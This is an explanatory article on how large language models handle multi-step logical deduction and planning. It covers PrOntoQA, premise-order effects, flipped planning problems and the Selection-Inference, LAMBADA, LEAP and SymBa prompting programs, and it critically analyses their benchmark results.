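The 2022 problems use only modus ponens and at most five hops. For the follow-up, Saparov and colleagues built a second generator, PrOntoQA-OOD. OOD stands for "out of demonstration", meaning the test problem differs in kind from the worked examples. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5, which ranged from 11 to 540 billion parameters, and graded only the written proofs.

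The new generator has six deduction rules: modus ponens, joining statements with "and", taking "and" statements apart, adding an alternative with "or", proof by cases, and proof by contradiction. Given worked examples of the relevant rule, most of the models could use each one reasonably well. FLAN-T5, the smallest, could use only modus ponens and the rule for taking "and" statements apart.

When the examples covered only the other rules, the models could still handle "and", "or" and, to some extent, modus ponens, but not proof by cases or contradiction. Both of these start from an assumption that is not a known fact. For example, a proof by contradiction that Alex is not mean assumes that Alex is mean, derives something that conflicts with the facts, and rejects the assumption. Ordinary forward chaining from facts never introduces such an assumption, which comes from the goal. GPT-3.5 often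 used modus tollens instead of proof by contradiction. Given that mean things are not blue and Alex is blue, it concluded directly that Alex is not mean. The stronger models could write proofs by cases and contradiction after seeing examples of them, so without those examples they seem to have failed mainly because they tended not to try these methods, rather than because they were unable to use them.

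The follow-up also gives some evidence on how much the models were copying. In one experiment, each worked example showed a single rule, while the test proof combined several. In all but three comparisons, the models did about as well as when the examples also combined rules, and PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes did better. In another experiment, the worked examples had depth two and the test proofs had depths of up to five. Accuracy fell as the test proofs got deeper, but it also fell when the examples were as deep as the test proofs. Copying the length of the examples therefore can't have been the main reason the models succeeded.

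Copying did matter in some cases. When the worked examples had no distractors but the test problem did, GPT-3.5 sometimes listed one irrelevant rule after another before reaching a conclusion. The other models were mostly unaffected.

The new grading closes the loophole in the Fae example by requiring each step to come directly after one of its premises. It also makes the test depend more on writing the proof forward, since a proof that starts with the goal would fail.

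### What later models score

PrOntoQA is a generator, so two scores on it may come from rather different problems. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) chose five-hop problems with invented names as the hardest version. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) used one to three hops, real words arranged into false statements, and distractors. They also told models which direction to reason in, which Saparov and He had not done. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from about 300 problems per cell.

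| Model | No strategy given | Told to chain forward | Told to chain backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47 | 69 | 56 |
| Gemini-Pro | 48 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 95 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83 | 97 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73 | 98 | 93 |

The two weakest models gained much more from forward instructions than from backward ones. For the others, the gap was five points or less, and GPT-4 did better with backward instructions. McGinness and Baumgartner also checked whether the required steps appeared in the requested order, which tests only the order in which they were written. Most models followed the forward instructions more faithfully, but Claude 3 Opus was an exception because it kept writing the rules before the facts.

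McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, added reasoning models from June 2025, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect. By November 2026 the test no longer separated even small, cheap models. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, gave 200 PrOntoQA problems to five of them, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, and all scored between 98 and 100 percent with a chain of thought. When asked for only the label, four still scored 100 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 76. The visible steps are therefore no longer necessary for most of these models to reach the answer, which makes the steps a poorer guide to how the models found it.

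These scores measure only the labels, so the proofs may still contain misleading steps. The forks are also easy. Huang and colleagues measure a fork by its lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the correct next step. In the 2022 problems, the lookahead is never more than two. At "dumpus", the first round finds "not hot". At "zumpus", the first round finds "tumpus" and "feisty", and the second shows that nothing follows from "feisty". On proofs with longer wrong branches, *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports that the accuracy of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 began to collapse at a lookahead somewhere between 10 and 64.

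## Reversed premises and flipped planning problems

InstructGPT did worst on long proofs when the rules were listed in the reverse order of the proof, but this reversal also seems to have put the wrong branch first. Two later experiments change only the direction in which a problem is presented. One reorders the rules of a deduction, and the other swaps the start and goal of a planning problem.

### Five orders for the same proof

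*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Google models, PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each problem lists rules with invented words, such as "If kere and riff, then tess", followed by facts about Alice. The model has to prove that Alice has a further property. The property always follows, so the researchers ignored the label and accepted only proofs in which every step was valid. Each proof needs 4 to 12 rules, and each problem also contains 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules scattered among the relevant ones.

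To describe each order, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which compares it with the order in which forward chaining uses the rules. For every pair of relevant rules, they checked which one the problem lists first:

τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four rules form six pairs. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives τ = 1, and 4, 3, 2, 1 gives τ = −1. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 keeps three pairs in order and reverses three, so τ = 0.

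The table shows the percentage of valid proofs when the proof needs twelve rules.

| τ | GPT-4-turbo, no irrelevant rules | GPT-4-turbo, ten irrelevant rules | PaLM 2-L, no irrelevant rules | PaLM 2-L, ten irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof order) | 96.5 | 57.5 | 88.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 33.0 | 74.5 | 18.0 |
| 0 | 82.0 | 42.0 | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| −0.5 | 84.5 | 45.0 | 59.5 | 17.5 |
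| −1 (reversed) | 84.0 | 46.5 | 57.5 | 15.5 |

All four models scored highest when the rules were in proof order. On proofs this long, the two weaker models rarely succeeded with any other order. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 30 percent in proof order and at most 2 percent in any other. By contrast, on proofs of four to six rules with no irrelevant rules, GPT-4-turbo scored at least 98 percent whether the rules were in proof order, reversed or shuffled.

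Adding irrelevant rules lowered accuracy and tended to widen the gaps between rule orders. On twelve-rule proofs with five irrelevant rules, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 80.5 percent in proof order to 49.5 percent at τ = 0.5, and PaLM 2-L's fell from 64 percent to 32.5 percent when the rules were reversed.

The models' most common error was usually stating a fact they had not proved. On twelve-rule proofs without irrelevant rules, PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5 percent of its answers when the rules were listed in proof order and in 30 percent when the order was reversed. Chen and colleagues explain that the models tend to use rules in the order listed, and when the next rule does not apply yet, they make up the missing fact. *Premises Reordering in Forward Chaining Improves LLM Symbolic Reasoning* addresses this by putting the premises into forward-chaining order before the model solves the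 problem.

### Backward chaining, or rules that are close together?

GPT-4-turbo generally did better when the premises were in the exact reverse of proof order than when they were shuffled. GPT-3.5-turbo did too, but less consistently, and PaLM 2-L generally did worst with the reversed order. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reversed list allows backward chaining, since the rule that concludes the goal comes first and the rules that prove its conditions come after it.

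A simpler explanation is that reversing a list keeps related rules together. The order 4, 3, 2, 1 keeps consecutive steps of the proof next to each other, while 3, 1, 4, 2 separates all of them. A model could therefore chain forward by working up the reversed list. The prompts make this easier by putting the facts after the rules, so that the first rule of the proof is near the facts.

The published accuracies allow a partial test. Reversing any list changes the sign of τ but leaves every rule with the same neighbours. If closeness were all that mattered, accuracy would be about the same at 0.5 and −0.5, and the same at 1 and −1. These are the averages over the settings for which all five orders can be compared, twelve for GPT-4-turbo and, for PaLM 2-L, the eight with irrelevant rules:

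| τ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 83 | 70 | 68 | 74 | 76 |
| PaLM 2-L | 62 | 42 | 41 | 38 | 36 |

GPT-4-turbo's averages are roughly symmetrical, apart from an extra advantage for proof order, so closeness could explain much of the pattern. PaLM 2-L's averages keep falling from proof order to reversed order, so closeness seems to have helped it little.

GPT-4-turbo scored four points higher at τ = −0.5 than at τ = 0.5, which could result from backward chaining or from forward chaining that starts with the facts and works up the list. The errors don't distinguish between these explanations either. On twelve-rule proofs without irrelevant rules, GPT-4-turbo never wrongly declared the goal unprovable when the rules were reversed, compared with 10.5 percent of the time at τ = 0.5. So it was less likely to lose track of the proof. But it made up facts in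 12.5 percent of its answers to the reversed problems, compared with 1.5 percent when the rules were in proof order, and a backward reasoner should treat an unproved condition as a subgoal instead of asserting it. Chen and colleagues do not report how many proofs the models wrote from the goal down.

In a control experiment on PaLM 2-L, the order of the relevant rules affected accuracy much more than whether they were adjacent. The researchers put the relevant rules in a single block at the beginning, middle or end of a list that also had ten irrelevant rules. On eight-rule proofs, accuracy was 67 or 68 percent in proof order and 39 or 40 percent in reverse order, wherever the block was. When irrelevant rules separated the relevant ones, accuracy was almost the same, at 68.5 percent in proof order and 39.5 percent in reverse.

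This control would be more useful on GPT-4-turbo, since its preference for reversed lists is the one that needs explaining. Another useful test would move the second half of a twelve-rule proof in front of the first half. This order has a τ of about −0.09, close to that of a typical random order, but it keeps ten of the eleven neighbouring pairs together. If accuracy stayed well above the level for random orders, closeness would be the better explanation.

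Placing related clauses close together can also hurt performance. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compares the order in which a program constructed logical clauses with a random order. The order made a significant difference in every family of problems, but in one family shuffling improved performance. The paper attributes this improvement to breaking up runs of related clauses, which had suggested a misleading pattern that the models committed to too early.

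### Word problems with their sentences rearranged

Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of 220 pairs of school mathematics problems. Each pair consists of a problem from the GSM8K test set and a version that has the same answer but presents the sentences in a different order. The final sentence always stays in place.

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 of them on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. He ends up with 240 of them. The rearranged version puts the loss last but still places it on the way home. A model that follows the order of the sentences subtracts the 10 bills at the end and answers 290.

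| Model | Original order | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 |

GPT-4-turbo overlooked the order of events in 45 percent of the problems it solved in their original version but not in the rearranged one. In another 15 percent, the calculation needed a quantity that the text had not yet given.

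These drops probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary rearrangement. To help the people rewriting the problems, the researchers used a program that tried different orders until a model failed, and they kept that order if the answer was still the same. Some rearranged problems may also be harder for anyone to read. In a related test, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran an experiment that adds supposedly irrelevant information to GSM8K problems, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The large drop in accuracy reappeared, but it shrank drastically once the ambiguous problems were removed. R-GSM changes only the order of the information, so ambiguity may affect it less, but it should be checked the same way.

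### Has the order effect shrunk?

On short problems it has, at least for the strongest models. On harder ones it persists.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, rewrote mathematics problems so that the important conditions and numbers appeared either in the order of a known solution or in reverse. They chose problems whose original wording did not follow the order of the solution. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all did best with solution order. Compared with the original wording, solution order raised performance more than reverse order lowered it, and on AIME competition problems GPT-4o did slightly better with reverse order than with the original. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solution order raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, but the differences in majority-vote accuracy were marginal.

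Other reasoning models show larger effects. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports that shuffling the clues lowered QwQ 32B's accuracy from 42.5 to 35.8 percent on family-relationship puzzles and from 17.7 to 14.0 percent on seating puzzles.

The smallest effect is in Jiang and Zhai's *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave models up to 1,023 statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. But both orders were random, so the comparison doesn't test whether proof order helps. A model can also answer from a single statement about the person at the front, because that person is never behind anyone.

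Jiang and Zhai also reworded some statements, for example changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort still answered more than 99 percent of questions correctly in both versions. But with 2,048 people in the line, it scored 94 percent on the original version and 65 percent on the reworded and reshuffled one. Extra reasoning evidently makes a model less sensitive to how a problem is presented, up to some length, though order alone may not explain the gap at 2,048 people.

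*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that most models committed significantly fewer human-like fallacies when given the premises in reverse order.

### Order effects without a search

A model can be sensitive to order even when a task requires no search. Zhou and colleagues found this with Befunge, an obscure programming language in which a program can run from right to left. They asked GPT-4o to predict the output of short one-line programs, where each instruction determines what happens next. It did best on programs that ran strictly from left to right, and much worse when execution started at the right-hand end. Difficulty using text out of sequence is enough to produce such an effect, and it would hinder both forward and backward reasoners, so sensitivity to order doesn't show which direction a model searches in.

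A change in the score may also have little to do with reasoning. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports that shuffling raised GPT-4o's score and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o gained partly because it answered "yes" less often on a test where "no" was usually correct.

A model may reach the same answer for every premise order while processing each order differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2 and several irrelevant equations, in 50 different orders. The more accurate models tended to have internal representations that separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. These correlations don't show that the separation improves accuracy, and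 on the deepest problems the relationship weakened after adjusting for model size.

### Exchanging the start and the goal

Reordering premises leaves the model free to search in either direction. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, instead told GPT-4o where to begin. They used three kinds of planning problem:

- **Graph planning.** Find the shortest path between two nodes in a network of 10 or 12. The path always has five nodes.
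- **Array transformation.** Turn one list of numbers into another using a few operations. For example, reversing [0, 1, 3], shifting it left and repeating it gives [1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 3].
- **Blocksworld.** Rearrange four coloured blocks into the required stacks.

In forward planning, the model writes the steps from start to goal. In backward planning, it writes them from goal to start. In flipped planning, it swaps the start and the goal, plans forward in the new problem, and then converts the result into a plan for the original problem.

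Take a small directed graph, in which connections work only one way. The start is node 1 and the goal is node 7.

| Original graph | Flipped graph |
|---|---|
| 1 points to 2, 3, 4 | 1 points to nothing |
| 2 points to 5 | 2 points to 1, 4 |
| 3 points to 6 | 3 points to 1 |
| 4 points to 2 | 4 points to 1, 5 |
| 5 points to 4 | 5 points to 2 |
| 6 points to 7 | 6 points to 3 |
| 7 points to nothing | 7 points to 6 |

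A forward breadth-first search reaches six new nodes, first 2, 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and then 7. A backward search reaches only 6, 3 and 1, because each node on this route has just one predecessor. But searching backward is awkward with the original list, because the model has to look through the right-hand side of every line to find what points to 7. In the flipped graph, it looks up 7, then 6, then 3, and gets the path 7, 6, 3, 1. Reversing this path gives the solution, 1, 3, 6, 7.

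GPT-4o had up to six attempts at each problem and checked its own plans before submitting one. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three settings for each kind of graph and for arrays, with 200 trials per setting. In the last column, each attempt used either the original or the flipped problem, chosen at random.

| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Original or flipped |
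|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected graphs | 87.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 94.8 |
| Directed graphs | 68.3 | 29.7 | 68.2 | 85.0 |
| Arrays | 67.5 | 62.2 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Blocksworld | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 48.5 |

### What flipping isolates

As the branching rule predicts, GPT-4o generally did better on graphs in a given direction when breadth-first search needed fewer steps that way. It could also identify the easier direction to some extent. When asked which end of the graph had fewer connections, it chose the direction with the smaller search 78.5 percent of the time on undirected graphs and 60.5 percent on directed ones.

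Backward planning did worse than flipped planning, although both search from the original goal to the original start with the same branching. The difference must therefore come from how the model handles the two versions, rather than from the problem's structure.

The undirected graphs provide the cleanest comparison. Their connections work both ways, so flipping changes only which node the prompt calls the start and which it calls the goal. The model has to write the same path in the same order in both conditions, yet it scored 11 points higher when the prompt presented the task as forward planning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from generating text from left to right, from biases in the training data, or both. Left-to-right generation alone can't explain this gap, because the correct output is identical. Familiarity with forward instructions seems a more likely explanation.

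The gap was 38 points on directed graphs, but flipping a directed graph also produces a new list that is easier to search from the goal, so much of the larger gap may reflect the format of the original list. GPT-4o had to write the new list itself and sometimes made mistakes, which helps explain why flipped planning did worse than forward planning in one of the three directed settings.

The other problems also affect the comparison. If the target array is twice as long as the starting one, the plan must include a repeat operation, which makes backward planning easier. When the only operations are shifts, reversals and swaps, the length never changes, and backward planning scored 36 percent, compared with 52 percent for planning on the flipped problem. In Blocksworld, the goal may specify the positions of only some blocks, so the flipped problem may start from an incomplete description that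 the model must first fill in.

Trying both the original and flipped problems worked best on average, partly because it produced more varied plans. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4o tried to move a block before unstacking it every time it planned forward. When given the flipped problem, it produced a different plan that avoided the mistake.

Later evidence on the backward weakness is mixed. *LogicTree* (2025) reports that models were more accurate at single forward inferences than at backward ones. But *BAR* (2025) found that planning back from the goal beat ordinary chain of thought in Minecraft. That task probably favours planning backward, because the start is far from the goal and offers many possible actions. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) describes a model that, after training on backward reasoning, chose its direction according to the type of mathematics problem, while the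 untrained models reasoned only forward. None of these experiments compares backward with flipped planning on the same problems, so they don't show whether the gap found in GPT-4o has shrunk.

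## Selection-Inference and LAMBADA: two prompting programs compared

Ren and colleagues told GPT-4o which end of a problem to start from, but the model still had to run the whole search itself. Ordinary code can run the search instead and call a language model only for small steps, such as matching a rule to a goal or drawing a single conclusion. The code then fixes the direction of the search, as in the classical algorithms. In 2022, researchers at Google compared a program of this kind that works forward with one that works backward, and the backward one did much better.

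### Selection-Inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, began by testing DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 reasoning tasks. The models were fairly good at single inferences but poor at chaining several together. The researchers therefore wrote a program that asks for one inference at a time:

1. In the selection call, the model sees the question and the full list of statements, and picks a few that together allow one inference.
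2. In the inference call, the model sees only the selected statements and writes what follows from them.
3. The code adds this conclusion to the list and returns to step 1.

In Selection-Inference, the code has the model score every statement on the list, takes the most probable one, and repeats this until the selection is complete. It uses scoring because the model often made up facts when the researchers let it write out its selection. The inference call hides the question so that the model cannot skip the reasoning and guess the answer. The loop runs for a fixed number of steps, and the last conclusion is the answer.

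Selection-Inference is a goal-directed form of forward chaining. Each step derives a new statement from known ones, but the prompt includes the goal each time the model selects which statements to use.

A Gopher model with 7 billion parameters averaged 59 percent on ten tasks when it ran inside Selection-Inference with five worked examples in the prompt. The same model scored 41 percent with a chain of thought and 3 percent when it answered directly. A Gopher model forty times as large reached only 44 percent with a chain of thought.

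Nearly all the difficulty of the search is in the selection call. When Creswell and colleagues trained separate models for selection and inference, the inference model was more than 99 percent accurate after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and still did worse on problems with longer proofs. Creswell and colleagues point out that the early selections in a long proof require planning, since their value depends on what comes later.

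### LAMBADA

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) implements the recursive backward procedure in code and calls a language model for four tasks within it. The capitalised names below are these calls.

```
LAMBADA(goal, depth)
    result := FACT-CHECK(goal)
    if result is "proved" or "disproved", return result
    if depth = 0, return "unknown"
    for each rule in RULE-SELECTION(goal), shortest first
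        subgoals := GOAL-DECOMPOSITION(rule, goal)
        if LAMBADA(s, depth - 1) is "proved" for every s in subgoals
            if SIGN-AGREEMENT(rule, goal), return "proved"
            otherwise return "disproved"
    return "unknown"
```

In the fact check, the model picks the fact most relevant to the goal and determines whether it proves the goal, contradicts it, or does neither. If it does neither, the program sets that fact aside and tries once more. To select rules, the model identifies each rule's conclusion and compares it with the goal. The conclusions don't change during a problem, so the model has to identify them only once.

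Goal decomposition turns a rule's conditions into subgoals about the individual in the goal. Sign agreement handles the word "not". If only one of the goal and the rule's conclusion contains "not", proving the rule's conditions refutes the goal.

The program tries shorter rules first because they tend to have fewer conditions to prove. It also stores results for reuse and abandons a branch when a subgoal on it repeats an earlier one.

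### One problem through both programs

Creswell and colleagues use this problem as a worked example:

1. If someone is red, they are nice.
2. If someone is kind and red, they are white.
3. If someone is nice, they are kind.
4. Fiona is red.

The goal is "Fiona is not white". If every call goes well, Selection-Inference takes three steps:

| Step | Selected statements | Conclusion added to the list |
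|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1; Fiona is red | Fiona is nice |
| 2 | Rule 3; Fiona is nice | Fiona is kind |
| 3 | Rule 2; Fiona is kind; Fiona is red | Fiona is white |

The last conclusion contradicts the goal, so the answer is "false". The model chooses from four statements in the first step, five in the second and six in the third. The third selection is also the hardest to get right because it has to combine a rule with two separate facts. If the number of steps were fixed at two, the loop would end with "Fiona is kind", which doesn't settle the question. A fourth step could only repeat something already on the list.

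LAMBADA starts from the goal, here with a depth limit of three:

| Goal | Depth left | Fact check | Rule selected | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona is not white | 3 | Unknown | 2 | Fiona is kind; Fiona is red |
| Fiona is kind | 2 | Unknown | 3 | Fiona is nice |
| Fiona is nice | 1 | Unknown | 1 | Fiona is red |
| Fiona is red | 0 | Proved | None | None |

LAMBADA then passes the results back up. Fiona is nice, so she is kind. The program has already stored the result for "Fiona is red", so both conditions of rule 2 hold. Rule 2 concludes "white" but the goal is "not white", so the signs disagree and LAMBADA returns "disproved". With a depth limit of two, it would have stopped at "Fiona is nice" and returned "unknown".

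Both programs use the same three rules but in opposite orders. The problem doesn't branch in either direction, so neither program has to search more than the other.

### The comparison on PaLM 540B

Kazemi and colleagues ran LAMBADA, Selection-Inference and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. Most of the problems came from ProofWriter, a dataset that Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark published in 2021. It contains computer-generated facts and rules in simple English, about people who are kind or rough and animals that chase each other. Unlike in PrOntoQA, a rule can have several conditions, and several rules can lead to the same conclusion. Kazemi and colleagues chose a version in which the facts and rules can prove a goal, disprove it, or leave it "unknown". The hardest part of the dataset requires up to five hops.

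The table shows how much more accurate LAMBADA was at depth five, in percent.

| Test | Gain over chain of thought | Gain over Selection-Inference |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter with unknown goals | 44 | 56 |
| PrOntoQA | 37 | 113 |

These are relative gains, so 44 percent means 1.44 times as many correct answers. The 113 percent gain on PrOntoQA is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Selection-Inference did worse than guessing there. Even if LAMBADA answered every problem correctly, Selection-Inference scored at most 47 percent on a test with two possible answers. Kazemi and colleagues confirm that it did worse than always giving the more common answer would have. It tended to answer "disproved", while most goals at that depth were true.

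LAMBADA also needed fewer calls to the model than Selection-Inference. On ProofWriter, it made 3.8 times fewer at depth one and 11.8 times fewer at depth five, though still many more than chain of thought, which needs only one.

The program depends on a strong model. Rule selection was the least accurate of the four tasks even with PaLM 540B. With a 62-billion-parameter version, rule selection and fact checking, which require the model to compare a goal with many statements at once, became much less accurate, while the other two tasks were about as accurate as before. With 8 billion parameters, all four became much less accurate, and some were close to chance.

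The researchers also read the proofs for a sample of 50 depth-five ProofWriter problems that chain of thought had answered correctly, leaving out problems with unknown goals. Only 28 percent of the proofs were correct, and in 48 percent the main error was a made-up fact or rule. In one problem, the model had to decide whether the bear likes the cow, and it answered that this was true by citing it as a given fact, which it was not. Most of LAMBADA's proofs were correct.

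A model can get these answers right without a proof because the problems contain clues. When the test leaves out unknown goals, goals with the word "not" are mostly false and goals without it are mostly true. In 9 percent of the problems that need at least one hop, a rule's conclusion is identical to the goal, and in nearly all of these the goal is true. Label accuracy on this version is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

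### Did the direction make the difference?

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that backward chaining is a better choice than forward chaining for this kind of reasoning, but one of their own experiments complicates this. They rewrote the worked examples for chain of thought so that each proof ran from the goal back to the facts. The answers were about as accurate as before, somewhat better without unknown goals and somewhat worse with them, but the proofs were much worse. Kazemi and colleagues infer that writing proofs backward is not enough and that dividing the work into separate calls is essential.

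Their four methods can be arranged like this:

| Direction | One continuous text | Separate calls controlled by code |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference |
| Backward | Backward chain of thought | LAMBADA |

The backward method does better only in the second column, but it should do better in both if direction alone explained the gain. In the second column, the two programs also differ in several ways besides direction.

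The two programs differ in how they stop. LAMBADA stops when it has settled the goal, run out of matching rules or reached its depth limit. Selection-Inference runs for a fixed number of steps and cannot tell whether no proof exists or it has just not found one. This is a particular handicap when some goals are unknown, but it can be fixed without giving up forward chaining. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) keeps the forward steps of Selection-Inference but, as Kazemi and colleagues mention, adds a module trained to decide when to stop.

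Selection-Inference also repeats conclusions. Kazemi and colleagues looked at ProofWriter problems in which it had missed an existing proof. Its five conclusions were all different in only 29 percent of these problems, and all the same in 7 percent. The classical forward loop never adds a statement twice, although Kazemi and colleagues suggest that forward chaining in general may have this weakness. A few lines of code could have rejected the repeats, and LAMBADA has such code for its subgoals.

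The selection tasks also differ. Selection-Inference has to find several statements that fit together, choosing them one at a time, and it cannot undo a bad first choice. LAMBADA only compares each rule's conclusion with the goal. Kazemi and colleagues argue that forward chaining requires searching through combinations of statements. Their example has seven facts about a woman called Anne and five rules about who is white. A useful selection consists of one rule and two facts, and there are 220 ways to choose three statements from the twelve.

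But a forward program doesn't have to choose among combinations. It can scan the five rules one by one, much as LAMBADA does, and check whether each rule's conditions are known. The linear-time forward algorithm from 1984 would lower a counter at most ten times, once for each condition. Three of the five rules apply to Anne, so the example is also easier than the paper suggests by showing only one solution.

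They also argue that forward chaining gets harder as it goes on, because every conclusion lengthens the list of statements to select from. On PrOntoQA, later conclusions of Selection-Inference were indeed less likely to belong to the proof. But the list grows slowly. If it starts with 20 statements, the fifth selection is from 24. The researchers also measured this decline only on true goals for which Selection-Inference had failed to find a proof. In PrOntoQA, one step onto the wrong branch tends to lead to others, as it did for InstructGPT, so the decline may mostly reflect earlier mistakes.

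PrOntoQA also favours backward programs, because its problems fork only in the forward direction. ProofWriter is fairer, because a backward search also has to choose between rules. In one of the problems that Kazemi and colleagues print, LAMBADA has to decide whether "Dave is not green" is true. Two rules could settle this, and the program tries the shorter one. To use that rule, it has to prove that Dave is nice, and to prove that, it has to prove that Dave is green. The search has now returned to the original question, but the loop check detects only exact repeats and misses this one because it lacks the "not".

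After several dead ends, LAMBADA tries the other rule and finds a proof. Dave is white and young, so he is kind; he is kind and young, so he is cold; cold things are blue, so he is blue; and he is blue and cold, so he is green. A forward search could have started with the two facts about Dave and followed these steps directly, though it might also have derived other facts along the way. LAMBADA's lead over Selection-Inference was about half as large on ProofWriter as on PrOntoQA, while its lead over chain of thought was slightly larger on ProofWriter.

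A conventional program can easily solve problems of this size by chaining forward or backward. Ten rules with two conditions each, applied to four individuals, give 80 conditions to check. A computer can derive every consequence in far less time than a language model takes to answer one call. LAMBADA's advantage is therefore that it makes fewer model calls, and this depends on how the two programs use the model. A forward program could have the model read each rule once to identify its conditions and conclusion, then do all the chaining in code.

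That program would also be a better comparison for LAMBADA. It would check rules one at a time, discard repeats, and stop when it reached the goal or had nothing left to derive. Without that comparison, the results show that LAMBADA is a better program than Selection-Inference, but not how much of its advantage comes from working backward.

### Looking ahead while working forward

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, improved the forward program without reversing it. Their system, LEAP, also alternates between selecting statements and deducing something from them. But it considers several selections at each step, and for each of them it simulates a few further deductions before choosing. A smaller model, the verifier, estimates how likely each simulated deduction is to prove the goal. The score of a selection s is

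score(s) = log p(s) + α · max log v(goal | d)

Here p(s) is the probability that the model assigns to selection s, v is the verifier's estimate, d ranges over the simulated deductions, and α sets the weight of the lookahead. In the Fae example, after "Fae is a carnivore", the rules lead to "Fae is a mammal" and "Fae is not herbivorous". The lookahead from the second conclusion matches the goal, so the rule that produces it gets a much better score. LEAP applies a similar score to the deductions themselves.

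With GPT-3.5-turbo, which did not reveal its probabilities, the lookahead alone decided the ranking. The table gives accuracy on PrOntoQA in percent.

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76 | 72 | 66 |
| Selection-Inference | 92 | 65 | 53 |
| LEAP | 92 | 81 | 70 |
| LEAP with a retrained verifier | 91 | 81 | 73 |

At depth five, LEAP scored 17 to 20 points higher than Selection-Inference, although both work forward. Much of Selection-Inference's weakness therefore came from choosing steps without looking ahead. LEAP's lead over chain of thought at that depth is less certain, since each figure has a margin of error of about nine points. PrOntoQA also suits LEAP, because two rounds of lookahead are enough to identify the right branch at any of its forks.

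Lookahead made LEAP slower and more likely to accept unprovable goals as proved. On another set of problems, where LEAP used small models and looked two steps ahead, each problem took 31 seconds instead of 2.8. The false proofs arise because a hard search for deductions that the verifier scores highly also finds some that it scores highly by mistake. Averaged over different thresholds for accepting a proof, accuracy on provable goals rose from 42 to 86 percent with lookahead, but accuracy on unprovable goals fell from 78 to 54 percent. Zhao and colleagues then trained the verifier on false proofs that the system itself had found, which raised accuracy on unprovable goals to 82 percent and left accuracy on provable goals almost unchanged. A backward program that accepted a subgoal as proved because it looked plausible could have the same problem.

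### SymBa: a solver in control

Lee and Hwang (2024) kept the backward direction in *SymBa* but gave a conventional logic solver control of the proof. They started from the observation that earlier language-model programs had left out parts of SLD resolution, the form of backward chaining that Prolog uses.

Least-to-most prompting, in which the model first lists all the subquestions and then answers them in order, has no backtracking. If the list is wrong, the program cannot replace it. LAMBADA does backtrack, but it doesn't keep track of who or what a variable stands for across subgoals. Lee and Hwang give this example:

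- Alan is young.
- Bob is young.
- Bob is round.
- If someone is young and round, then Charlie is cold.

To prove that Charlie is cold, Prolog tries Alan, fails to show that he is round, and goes back to try Bob. LAMBADA checks separately whether someone is young and whether someone is round. It can use Alan to prove the first and Bob to prove the second, which gives the right answer through an invalid proof. If we delete "Bob is young", nobody is known to be both young and round, but LAMBADA would still conclude that Charlie is cold.

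LAMBADA also cannot pass a result from a subgoal back up to the goal. Given that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, LAMBADA can find that he runs nine sprints and that each is 60 metres long, but it cannot multiply the two numbers. It therefore scores zero on arithmetic problems. Kazemi and colleagues designed it only for proving and refuting statements.

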